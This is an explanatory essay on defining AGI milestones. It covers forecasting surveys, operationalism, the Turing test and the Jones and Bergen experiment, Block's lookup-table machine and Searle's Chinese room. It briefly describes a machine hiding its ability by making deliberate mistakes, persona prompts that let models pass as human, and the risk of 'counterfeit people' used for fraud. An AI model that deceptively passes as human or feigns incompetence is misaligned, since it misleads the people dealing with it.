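# Defining advanced AI milestones by behaviour or by mechanism

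## What it means to define a milestone by behaviour or by mechanism

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system with the breadth of human cognitive ability. Researchers forecast when it will arrive, companies sign contracts that depend on it, and governments write rules for systems that might come near it, but they have no agreed definition. Under a behavioural definition, any system that performs the stated tasks qualifies, however it does so. A mechanistic definition also requires a stated kind of internal process or structure, such as reasoning from a general model of a situation. Other definitions use an easily measured proxy for ability, such as the amount of computation used to train a system or the money it earns.

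### Two wordings of one milestone

Small differences in a definition can move a forecast by decades. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 who had recently published at leading AI venues. They asked 1,714 of them when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They instead asked 774 respondents about "full automation of labor", the point when every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". Both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

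Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted the cumulative distribution function of a gamma distribution, a curve that climbs from 0 towards 1 as the years pass, to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. The average curve reached 50% in 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and in 2116 for full automation of labour.

If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence, because once machines do every task better and more cheaply than people, no occupation is left in which people do better. The probability of full automation by any given year should therefore be at least as high. Yet researchers have each time put full automation later than high-level machine intelligence, with a gap of 75 years in the 2016 survey, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023.

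Grace and colleagues do not know why. They note that only the first question came with an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, and that respondents who saw the second had just been thinking about particular jobs such as truck driver and surgeon. In the preprint of the same work, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) also suspected that people picture physical work when they think of occupations but not when they think of tasks, and that some read "full automation" as adoption, which the question had excluded. That misreading is easy to make. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and human researchers checked, describes full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

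Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how far their own research areas had come towards human-level performance, and extrapolated from the answers. The median projection was 19 years, which favours the earlier date because it is close to the 24 years from the question about tasks and far from the 93 years from the question about occupations. However, the projection covers single research areas and ignores any acceleration.

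The 2023 dates are now history. AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, ran another round in 2024 and has described the results as "coming soon". Other groups have asked since, each with its own milestone:

- For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a panel considered a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If so, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record in forecasting) in 2047.
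- Participants in a survey described in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* had a median of 2030 for "human-level machine intelligence", here meaning AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task.
- Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. This is roughly the point at which a company would sooner lose all its human researchers than its automated ones.

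Definitions do not explain all of this spread. The panel's milestone leaves out physical work and allows a higher cost, so it ought to be easier to reach than high-level machine intelligence, yet the experts' date for it is no earlier. The date depends on the panel agreeing, which may add some delay. The forecasters also differ. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the participants in the AI Futures Project's survey, with some admitted oversimplification, as junior AI professionals with views common in the AI safety community. Sarma and colleagues found that even people with similar training disagree substantially when they use the same definition and look at the same data. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and finds that superforecasters and AI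 experts had both expected too little progress, which is a reason to give the older medians less weight.

### Operationalism and what replaced it

One response to this confusion is to make the test the definition. If AGI means passing a named set of tests, nobody needs to argue about what the word covers. The Harvard physicist Percy Bridgman proposed the general form of this idea, later known as operationalism, in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), Bridgman came to it partly through laboratory work. He produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him, and every existing gauge broke down, so he had to devise new ways of measuring before he could say what pressure he had reached. The other influence was Einstein's special theory of relativity. Before Einstein, physicists had talked about distant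 events happening "at the same time" without specifying how to find out whether they did.

Bridgman's answer was that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". His main example was length. We measure a table by laying a rod along it. We cannot lay rods to the moon, so we time a beam of light going there and back. Distant stars are too far even for that, so astronomers use longer chains of inference. Bridgman concluded that these are different concepts of length and that, strictly, each should have its own name. He allowed scientists to keep a single name if two procedures gave the same numbers wherever both could be used, but only as a practical convenience. Agreement over short distances does not prove that rods and light signals measure the same thing at other distances.

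The doctrine had its greatest influence in psychology, where the subject matter is harder to observe. Edward Tolman, who studied problem-solving in rats, treated hunger for experimental purposes as time since last feeding. Other laboratories could reproduce this measure, but if hunger means nothing more than hours since feeding, a sick rat that refuses food after a day without any is still very hungry.

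Donald Gillies stated the general objection in 1972. If a measuring method completely defines a concept, the method is automatically valid, and it makes no sense to ask whether it measures the right thing. Suppose AGI means a score of 90% on a certain exam, and a developer trains a model on leaked exam questions until it scores 95%. A strict operationalist has to accept that the model is AGI. If the model then fails a fresh exam of the same kind, that result cannot count against the first, because the fresh exam is a new operation and so defines a new concept. This could realistically happen, since Sarma and colleagues report that researchers have documented contamination, the presence of test material in training data, across widely used AI benchmarks. Carl Hempel had already objected in 1966 that a separate concept for every procedure would leave science with endless concepts and no way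 to unify them. By 1938, Bridgman himself had conceded that identifying meaning with operations was "obviously going too far when taken out of context".

Psychologists continued to require explicit tests but gave up the claim that a test fully defines a concept. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl's 1955 work on construct validity is part of this later approach. Construct validity is how well a test measures the property it is supposed to measure. Researchers judge it by whether the results fit what else they have reason to believe about that property. If an exam measures general ability, for example, high scorers should also cope with reworded questions and unfamiliar subjects. When they do not, researchers can say that the exam is faulty, which they could not do under strict operationalism.

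A test also has to be validated for a particular population. A professional exam is a fair guide to a person's competence because people who pass it can usually do many related things it leaves out. Those abilities may not occur together in a machine. The exam's validity for humans therefore doesn't establish its validity for AI systems. Applying it to them is much like extending the word "length" from measurements with rods to measurements with light signals. This concern with extending concepts is the part of Bridgman's thinking that has held up best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* cite a moderate version of operationalism, defended by Hasok Chang in 2004, which doesn't reduce meaning to measurement and treats operationalism as an account of how concepts extend to new domains.

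Construct validity presupposes some idea of the property being measured, and everyday ideas of intelligence are vague. Rudolf Carnap dealt with vague concepts by explication, which replaces them with more precise ones that are fit for a stated purpose. He worked out the method in 1950 for the concept of probability, and Wang's *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* applies his four requirements to intelligence. The new concept should be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful for research, and simple. A definition that ordinary people fail describes something other than intelligence, but one that depends on specifically human traits rules out machine intelligence from the start. The requirements can also conflict, since a simpler definition may guide research less well, and Wang accepts that researchers will weigh them differently. An explication is therefore better or worse for a particular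 purpose, and people with different purposes can reasonably choose different ones.

### Four things a definition can count

Wang offers a compact notation for comparing definitions. Write a system as ⟨P, S, A⟩, where P is the sequence of things it perceives, S the sequence of internal states it goes through and A the sequence of actions it takes. Let H be a human and C a computer. A definition of machine intelligence then amounts to a statement of the respect in which C must resemble H. The most demanding version, simulation of the brain, requires resemblance in all three:

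P<sub>C</sub> ≈ P<sub>H</sub>, S<sub>C</sub> ≈ S<sub>H</sub>, A<sub>C</sub> ≈ A<sub>H</sub>.

A behavioural definition drops the condition on the computer's internal states, S, and requires only that it act similarly given similar perceptions. Mechanistic definitions keep some condition on S, though usually a looser one than a match with the brain. For instance, they might require the system to reason from a general model of its situation.

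The notation describes a system while it is running. Many definitions in law and business instead concern the resources used to build the system or its effects once people use it. A definition can therefore be based on behaviour, mechanism, resources or effects, and one system can meet some of these definitions and fail others.

In tests, a hypothetical AI system called Ledger matches experienced professionals on 19 out of 20 kinds of office work. Researchers who examine its network find that it does this by retrieving and combining worked examples from an enormous store, without a general model of the problem. Its developer trained it with relatively little computation, 10<sup>23</sup> arithmetic operations. The developer has not released it, so it has earned no money and replaced no workers.

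| What the definition counts | Sample condition | Does Ledger meet it? | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Matches professionals on 90% of office tasks | Yes | Testers add unfamiliar tasks on which it fails |
| Internal mechanism | Reasons from a general model, without relying on stored cases | No | Retraining alters how it works, even if its scores stay the same |
| Inputs | At least 10<sup>25</sup> operations of training | No | The developer reaches the same ability by a more wasteful route |
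| Effects on the world | Carries out a tenth of paid office work | No | The developer releases it and customers adopt it |

In the last two rows, the answer can change while Ledger's abilities stay the same. A definition based on inputs can also err in the opposite direction, by admitting a weak system whose developer used a great deal of computation. The first two rows contain the older philosophical dispute. Someone who cares only about getting office work done has no reason to look inside Ledger, but someone who wants to know how it will handle a situation unlike any in its store does, because tests sample only some situations and the mechanism affects how it handles the rest. A defender of behavioural definitions can reply that the remedy is a wider set of tests.

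Real definitions diverge in the same way. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) uses five families of definition and evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only the family based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on a graded scale of capabilities, on a profile of human mental abilities, or on how efficiently a system learns new skills did not. The result for the economic family was inconclusive because there was too little evidence that the systems were replacing labour. Aguilera Briones did all the selecting and scoring alone, so the exercise is more an illustration than a measurement. But its central point, that the definitions measure different quantities, does not depend on the scores. More data about one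 quantity will not settle a disagreement about which quantity matters.

### Property, evidence and trigger

People who argue about milestones often conflate three questions: which property they have in mind, what would count as evidence that a system has it, and what should cause someone to act. For voting age, the three questions have different answers. The property lawmakers care about is something like mature judgement. Evidence of it might come from a person's conduct or a psychological assessment. The trigger is an eighteenth birthday, which is easy for officials to check and hard to dispute. The rule works even though few people believe that being eighteen is the same as being mature.

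For Ledger, the property might be general intelligence in some mechanistic sense. Test scores would then be evidence, perhaps weak, that Ledger has it, and what researchers found in the network would be evidence that it doesn't. A government could still decide, based on the scores, that a system able to do 19 kinds of office work needs an inspection before release, without taking any view about general intelligence. Much confusion comes from switching between these positions, as when someone argues that a system falls short of "true" intelligence and concludes that it needs no safeguards, or treats the crossing of a legal threshold as proof of a scientific discovery.

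Strict operationalism merges the first two questions because it treats the evidence for a property as the property itself. Grace and colleagues, by contrast, described a property but left open how anyone would establish that it had arrived. The Forecasting Research Institute described the system in detail and also gave a procedure for recognising it, which was the judgement of a majority of the panel. Sarma and colleagues recommend triggers to governments, suggesting that planners who assume slow progress revisit that assumption when AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or when AI carries out more than half of AI research. These triggers don't mention AGI.

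People use milestones for at least five purposes, and the three questions carry different weight in each. In science, a definition directs research and lets separate groups compare results, so the property comes first. A forecast can be scored only if the forecasters all accept the evidence when the date arrives. In contracts, money and rights depend on a milestone, and the parties will have opposite interests in whether it has been reached. In safety commitments, a developer promises to add safeguards or to stop at a stated level of ability, and the promise is of little use if the evidence appears only after the danger. Laws have to apply to companies that would prefer to avoid them, and the officials who enforce them may never see inside a model, which is one reason legislators have turned to limits on training compute.

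Aguilera Briones treats contractual and regulatory thresholds separately from descriptive definitions because the people who write the thresholds create rights and duties by decision. The accuracy of such a threshold matters, but so does who wrote it, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies that a system has met it, and who may revise it later.

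## The Turing test and the machines that passed it

The best-known behavioural definition is the Turing test. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) as a replacement for the question "Can machines think?" In the test, a machine tries to pass for a person. In 2025 two cognitive scientists, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, reported that language models had passed a standard version of it, and researchers still disagree about what that showed.

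### Turing's game

Turing's game begins with a man and a woman who sit apart from an interrogator. The interrogator knows them only as X and Y and has to work out which is which by asking them questions. They type their answers so that their voices don't identify them. The man tries to make the interrogator guess wrong. The woman tries to help, probably by telling the truth, though the man can claim to be doing the same. Turing then replaces the man with a machine and asks whether the interrogator will "decide wrongly as often" as before. In most later versions, the players' sex is irrelevant, and a machine and a person each try to convince the interrogator that they are the human.

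Turing thought the original question was "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He called it absurd to settle it by the ordinary use of "machine" and "think", since that would amount to an opinion poll. The game excludes looks, voice and strength but lets the interrogator raise almost any subject. His sample questions ask for a sonnet, a chess move and the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The imagined answer to the sum, given after a pause of about 30 seconds, is 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but he later explains that a machine playing the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, because perfect accuracy would give it away.

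The game places almost no conditions on what happens inside the machine. Turing limited it to digital computers, but he wanted to allow a machine whose builders, much like those of modern neural networks, could not satisfactorily explain how it worked because they had developed it largely by experiment.

Turing considered the objection that a machine might lose the game because its thinking is very different from a person's. He accepted that this objection was very strong, but answered that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does play well. Passing is therefore a reason to credit a machine with thought, but failing doesn't show that thought is absent. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) accordingly describes the test as a sufficient but not a necessary condition for intelligent behaviour.

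Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10<sup>9</sup> bits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that these figures belong to the prediction and not to the criterion, though many people have since treated them as the pass mark. A machine fulfils the prediction by fooling 30% of interrogators, which is a lower bar than fooling them as often as a person would. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, convinced 33% of the judges at a contest. This fulfilled the prediction at most, although some people declared the test passed.

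Turing gave most care to the objection about consciousness. Geoffrey Jefferson, a neurosurgeon, had said in 1949 that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". Turing replied that, in its most extreme form, this view means that only the machine itself could be sure it thinks. By the same reasoning, nobody can know that another person thinks. In practice we avoid the problem by "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He added that examiners already play a version of the game in oral examinations, to find out whether a candidate understands something or has only memorised it. In his example, an examiner asks a sonnet's author whether "a winter's day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and then objects that Christmas is a winter's day. The author answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one like Christmas.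 Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss a machine that could keep answering like this. He agreed that consciousness is mysterious but didn't think anyone had to solve the mystery before answering his question.

This reply is effective against anyone who demands direct access to a machine's mind, since we never have that access to each other's. It is less persuasive as a case for extending the polite convention to machines, because our evidence about other people goes beyond conversation. They have brains like ours and learned to speak much as we did. The philosophers Ned Block and John Searle later argued that the right answers could come from a process with no intelligence or understanding.

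### The Loebner Prize and Dennett's defence

On 8 November 1991, the Computer Museum in Boston hosted what its organisers billed as the first real Turing test. Hugh Loebner, a maker of theatre equipment, had established the prize. Shieber, a referee, reports that the organising committee knew no program could pass as human in a free conversation, so it limited each program and person to one topic and forbade the judges to use "trickery or guile". After equipment failures, ten judges each had about seven minutes with each of six programs and two people.

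Five of the ten judges took the winning program for a human. Its topic was "whimsical conversation", so even nonsensical replies fit the topic. Three judges also mistook a woman who answered questions about Shakespeare for a computer, at least one of them because she seemed to know more than any human would. According to Shieber, computer experts could readily tell the programs from the people. Many of the programs used the tricks of ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that picked out keywords and turned the user's sentences into questions.

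The contest ran every year until 2019, according to *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* judges that, by the end of the twentieth century, the entrants had come nowhere near the standard Turing envisaged.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett chaired the prize committee for three of its early years. In a foreword to *Parsing the Turing Test* (Epstein, Roberts and Beber, 2008), he called the contest a "truncated, dumbed down version" of the test. He had defended the full version in *Can Machines Think?* (1985), arguing that people underestimate its difficulty "by orders of magnitude" and that a computer would probably never pass it. Firschein (1986), in *Turing Tests*, quotes Dennett's view that Turing meant the game as a "conversation-stopper", a test demanding enough to convince the sternest sceptic. Dennett concluded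 that the unrestricted test is "plenty strong if well used" and that weakened versions were widespread.

Much of the difficulty of the Turing test comes from the interrogator's freedom to follow up. Turing's short exchange about the sonnet draws on poetic metre, Dickens, Christmas and what people like to be compared to, and the examiner chooses each question based on the last answer. A stock of prepared replies would soon run out. Fixed topics, short sessions and inexperienced judges all remove some of this difficulty, so a program's success under those conditions is little evidence of how it would do without them.

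### Jones and Bergen's experiment

By 2024, language models were doing well in a simpler version of the test, in which an interrogator talks to a single player and says whether it is human. A credulous interrogator can call every player human in that format. In the three-party format, the interrogator knows that exactly one of the two players is a machine and can compare them directly. In earlier three-party tests with older language models, interrogators had identified the machine more than 90% of the time.

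In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played four rounds as interrogator and four as the human "witness". The interrogator exchanged text messages with a human and a machine at the same time on a split screen for up to five minutes, then said which was the human. The final data covered 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages over 4.2 minutes.

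The machines were three language models and, for comparison, ELIZA. All three models received background information, such as recent news, and an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B also played with a longer prompt, which told them to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen had picked this persona after trying five prompts on seven models. The results with it therefore reflect a deliberate effort to bring out a model's best performance, known as elicitation.

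| System | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

*Share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human.*

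An interrogator who guessed at random would pick the machine as the human half the time, so Jones and Bergen counted a system as passing if its rate was not significantly below 50%. Careless interrogators could also produce a rate of 50%, which is why the experiment included ELIZA. Both groups identified ELIZA far more often than chance. GPT-4.5 with the persona scored significantly above 50% in both groups. The evidence for LLaMa is weaker because its 45% among undergraduates came from only 108 games, too few to rule out a true rate below 40%.

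Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games of 15 minutes each, with 205 Prolific workers, to test whether five minutes had been too short. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. Interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. Both language models passed, although GPT-5's lead over the human players was only marginally significant.

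Jones and Bergen leave tests of an hour or more, and tests with experts in AI or psychology as interrogators, to future work. Among their participants, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots consistently predicted accuracy. This suggests that ordinary familiarity is not enough, but it doesn't show how well a trained interrogator would do. Chatbots are a poor substitute for trained interrogators. *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a study in which seven chatbots, acting as judges, identified only three AI participants across 98 tests.

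More time may not help an untrained judge much either. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people tried to tell real online discussions from generated ones. They judged moderately long discussions more accurately than very short ones, but their accuracy fell back towards chance at 16 posts, perhaps because they lost focus.

Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study covering more kinds of behaviour, *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*. It included 72,191 tests of 37 AI systems on three language tasks and three vision tasks, with 1,916 human judges. They found that the gap between humans and AI was narrowing, which is a more cautious conclusion than saying that AI had passed.

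### What the pass established

In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) notes that some people think language models have passed the Turing test and so show signs of intelligence, some think they have passed it without being intelligent, and others deny that they have passed it. The press has mostly reported that they passed, as Rao (2026) did in *AI has passed the Turing test*.

GPT-4.5 clearly passed the test on the terms Jones and Bergen set. Turing's own standard was how often the interrogator guesses wrong when the game is played between a man and a woman. Jones and Bergen did not measure that rate, but GPT-4.5's 73% would probably exceed it.

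*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* replies that the models passed only "a very simple version" of the test, in which artificial limits on the conversation hid weaknesses that open-ended talk would expose. It also objects that a perfect imitation should never score above 50%. This second objection has some merit, because an interrogator who reversed every verdict on GPT-4.5 would have been right 73% of the time. Interrogators could therefore perceive a difference between the model and the human players, but they misread it, and they received no feedback between rounds that could have revealed their mistake. Jones and Bergen answer that real people also vary in how human they seem, and that a machine can win by matching what interrogators expect of a human. They acknowledge that the human players might have done as well as the model if they too had been told to act like an introverted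 19-year-old.

The 15-minute games partly answer the complaint about length, but Dennett's condition was that the test be "well used", and most interrogators did not use it well. In the five-minute games, 61% of conversations included small talk and only 12% included questions about knowledge or reasoning. The most accurate interrogators typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its instructions, though Jones and Bergen can't say whether these tactics worked or whether more skilful people chose them. The pass is good evidence that the models can pass as human in casual conversation, but much weaker evidence that they could do so under the probing examination Turing and Dennett had in mind. GPT-5, the newest model in the experiment, dates from 2025, so the results also don't settle how current models would do in such an examination.

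Jones and Bergen favour a third reading, that the test measures humanlikeness rather than intelligence. The persona prompt raised GPT-4.5 from 36% to 73% without changing the network. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that the models can seem human but are less able to work out for themselves how to do it. Working that out is arguably part of intelligence, so the prompt supplied something the test was supposed to require of the model.

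GPT-4o's result is even harder to reconcile with the idea that the test measures intelligence. It did no better than ELIZA, although it can write programs and explain physics and ELIZA can do neither. This doesn't contradict Turing, who never treated failure as proof that a machine could not think, but it does mean that the win rate has poor construct validity as a scale of intelligence. Some interrogators chose ELIZA because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. Others correctly picked the human because that player didn't know something. The mistake about the Shakespeare enthusiast in 1991 came from similar reasoning, but ignorance had since become a reliable clue. To pass, a machine that knows more than people has to hide it, just as Turing's imagined player got its sum wrong. The test is therefore badly suited to marking any level of ability above human level.

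The Turing test is much better suited to the narrower purpose of checking whether software could pose as a person in a brief online exchange. Short conversations with ordinary people are close to that situation, so Jones and Bergen's result is nearly direct evidence that it could. They warn of "counterfeit people" who could be used for fraud or political manipulation.

Nobody had to decide officially which reading was right, because no law, contract or safety plan depended on the result. Loebner had reportedly set aside $100,000 for the first program to pass the full test, but his contest ended six years before Jones and Bergen announced a pass.

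## The lookup-table machine and the Chinese room

The doubts about GPT-4.5's pass mostly concern how well the interrogators used their five minutes. Around 1980, the philosophers Ned Block and John Searle published arguments that would apply even to a flawless pass under expert questioning. Each imagined a system that gives all the right answers by a process that seems to involve no thought.

### Block's argument

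Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) begins by looking for the best behavioural definition of intelligence, where "intelligence" means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else. The crudest version, the operationalist one, equates intelligence with passing the Turing test, so the test can never be wrong. Defining intelligence as a disposition to pass is better, because one bad day or lucky guess then doesn't decide whether something is intelligent. But the result still depends on judges, who may reject an intelligent machine for its odd style or be fooled by a program as simple as ELIZA. Block therefore drops the judge and requires sensible replies instead. For the sake of argument, he grants his opponents that "sensible" can be defined without already assuming what intelligence is.

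His last change is to replace "disposition" with "capacity", because a paralysed person, or one who has decided to play dumb, is not disposed to give sensible replies but still has the capacity to. The new wording also seems to avoid the problem of pretence. People can act as if they are in pain when they are not, but it is hard to see how anything could keep up a perfect pretence of intelligence without being intelligent. The resulting definition of conversational intelligence is the capacity to produce sensible replies to any sequence of remarks.

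Block then describes a machine that has this capacity. A typist can produce only a finite number of strings of sentences in an hour. Some of those strings read as conversations in which at least one party always replies sensibly. A large, well-funded team lists all of these, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say at each point. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the strings that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the interrogator's next remark, the machine finds the strings that begin with the three sentences so far and types the fourth sentence from one of them. Philosophers now call this machine Blockhead.

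The argument runs as follows:

1. If the behavioural definition is correct, anything with the capacity to reply sensibly to any remarks is intelligent.
2. Blockhead has that capacity for conversations of up to an hour, and its programmers could in principle prepare it for any other fixed length.
3. Blockhead is not intelligent. It only finds and copies out replies, and the intelligence on display is that of its programmers.
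4. The behavioural definition is therefore false, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

Block calls this conclusion psychologism. It does not require machines to think as people do. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose minds turn out to work on quite different principles. He thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. Psychologism rules out at least one way of producing behaviour and leaves the others open.

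The argument depends mainly on the claim that Blockhead is not intelligent. Block supports it with the case of Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and seems brilliant against both, but is copying each grandmaster's moves into the other game. Once we learn this, the games are no longer evidence that Jones has any talent. An obvious objection is that every computer owes its abilities to its programmers. Block answers that a machine built to learn and solve problems would use its own abilities, whereas if Blockhead makes a pun, a programmer thought of that pun for that exact conversation. He adds that a copy of Blockhead assembled by cosmic accident, with no programmers, would be just as stupid, because its processing would be just as elementary.

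Block admits that he cannot say what richer processing would consist of. His argument doesn't require him to, since we can reject a definition of life that includes paper clips without having a better one. But his argument therefore refutes a behavioural definition without supplying a mechanistic one.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, argues that the fault lies in Blockhead's linguistic behaviour, not in its processes. If that were right, a behavioural definition could still work. Blockhead's conversation has a gap because it knows nothing of events after its programmers finished. Block had already answered that someone stranded on an island for 25 years would be equally ignorant but still intelligent.

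### The size of the table

Blockhead could not exist. Suppose the interrogator has a keyboard with 30 characters and types 500 of them in all, which is about 100 words. The number of possible inputs is

30<sup>500</sup> = 10<sup>500 × log₁₀ 30</sup> ≈ 10<sup>739</sup>.

The observable universe contains roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Even if each atom held a complete entry, the table would run out of atoms after 55 characters, the length of "What did you have for breakfast on the day you married?"

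Most of those inputs are gibberish, and a single puzzled reply might do for nearly all of them, but the table would still be too large without them. By a common estimate, English carries about one bit of information per character, which leaves about 2<sup>500</sup>, or 10<sup>150</sup>, plausible inputs of that length. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) counts 10<sup>400</sup> entries for conversations of 100 words drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000. Block's figure for an hour's conversation of 100 sentences was 10<sup>1500</sup>.

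Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. The behavioural definition is a claim about what intelligence is, so an imaginary case can refute it. Lawyers do the same when they show that a proposed definition of theft would cover an invented but plainly innocent act.

He also suggests ways of making the machine smaller. The test could use Basic English, which has only 850 words, but that still allows about 10<sup>293</sup> sequences of 100 words. More promisingly, he proposes a hybrid that combines a fairly small store of conversations with tricks like ELIZA's. It would only have to do as well as ordinary people, who get bored, misread questions and wander off the subject.

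### Shieber's reply

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007) accepts that Blockhead is logically possible but argues that this makes almost no practical difference to the test. He adds to the behavioural definition the condition that the machine must be able to reply sensibly without storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. A program that works out its replies can meet this condition, but a lookup table can't, because every further character multiplies the number of entries.

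It is hard to show from conversation alone that a machine meets a condition on its storage. Shieber starts with sampling. If a machine could handle fewer than half of all possible conversations, the probability that it would reply sensibly in at least three quarters of *k* conversations chosen at random would be below *e*<sup>−*k*/16</sup>. The bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 10<sup>27</sup> for 1,000. Repeated success is therefore very strong evidence that the machine could also handle a large share of the conversations nobody tried.

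To do this with a table, the machine would need entries for all those untried conversations. Shieber calculates that the universe could hold at most about 10<sup>200</sup> bits, a deliberately generous figure. At one bit per character, a table of that size could cover conversations of about 670 characters, or 140 words, which is less than a minute of speech. If the true capacity were 1,000 orders of magnitude greater, the limit would still be about 800 words. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), he revised the limit to 36.6 seconds, and to about 27 seconds after allowing for the time signals take to cross the store. A store one mile in radius, holding a terabit in each cubic centimetre, could cover only 5.6 seconds of conversation.

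These figures depend on the questions ranging freely. Shieber warns that an interrogator who keeps to subjects the program handles well will produce a convincing transcript that proves nothing. Jones and Bergen's interrogators often made small talk, which a program can sustain with far fewer stored replies than unpredictable questioning would require. The calculation also rules out only complete tables, not Block's hybrid. A defender of the test can reply that if a collection of tricks could handle any conversation, it would be hard to say how it differed from intelligence.

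Dennett had already proposed limiting the machine's resources in 1978, as the official respondent to an earlier version of Block's paper. He told Block that he accepted the behavioural definition with such a limit. Block answered that anyone who adds the limit has conceded psychologism. He also objected that if intelligent systems must avoid exponential growth altogether, people may not qualify, since our own minds may only postpone it for long enough. If postponing it is enough, a table might qualify too. The physical limits Shieber describes largely remove the second worry, because a complete table fails within a minute of conversation.

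Block is still right about the definition. Under the amended version, a compact program and a giant table could give exactly the same replies and receive different verdicts, so the verdict depends on more than behaviour. Shieber sums up his view as "Block is right, yet Dennett may be too" and defends the test as evidence rather than as a definition. A machine that passes a long test with unpredictable questions is overwhelmingly likely not to be a table, which is the one mechanism that Block clearly showed to be disqualifying.

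This leaves only a weak requirement on mechanism, which concerns size more than structure. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* makes size part of the definition by dividing the logarithm of the number of distinct responses a system can give by the number of bits it needs. A table with *m* entries of *b* bits each scores log<sub>2</sub> *m* / (*mb*). For a million entries of 100 bits, that is about 0.0000002, and the score falls as the table grows. The only thing to measure inside the machine is its storage. But a system could be compact and still lack whatever else intelligence requires. Block suggested that a computer that predicted a person's every word by calculating the motions of the particles in their body would not itself be thinking. He made a similar suggestion about a robot that simulates a person's psychological mechanisms, but later told Shieber that this second suggestion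 went too far.

### The Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argues against what he calls strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands things. His example is a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned and storms out without paying. The program used stored information about restaurants to answer questions about things the story didn't state, such as whether the man ate the hamburger.

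Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which Chinese symbols to hand back when he is given others, and he recognises the symbols only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch a story, another the questions and his own symbols the answers. With practice, his answers become as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand any of them. He has done everything a computer does when it runs a program, so Searle concludes that running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

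According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the paper, and the whole system understands Chinese even though he does not. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the entire system and still not understand Chinese.

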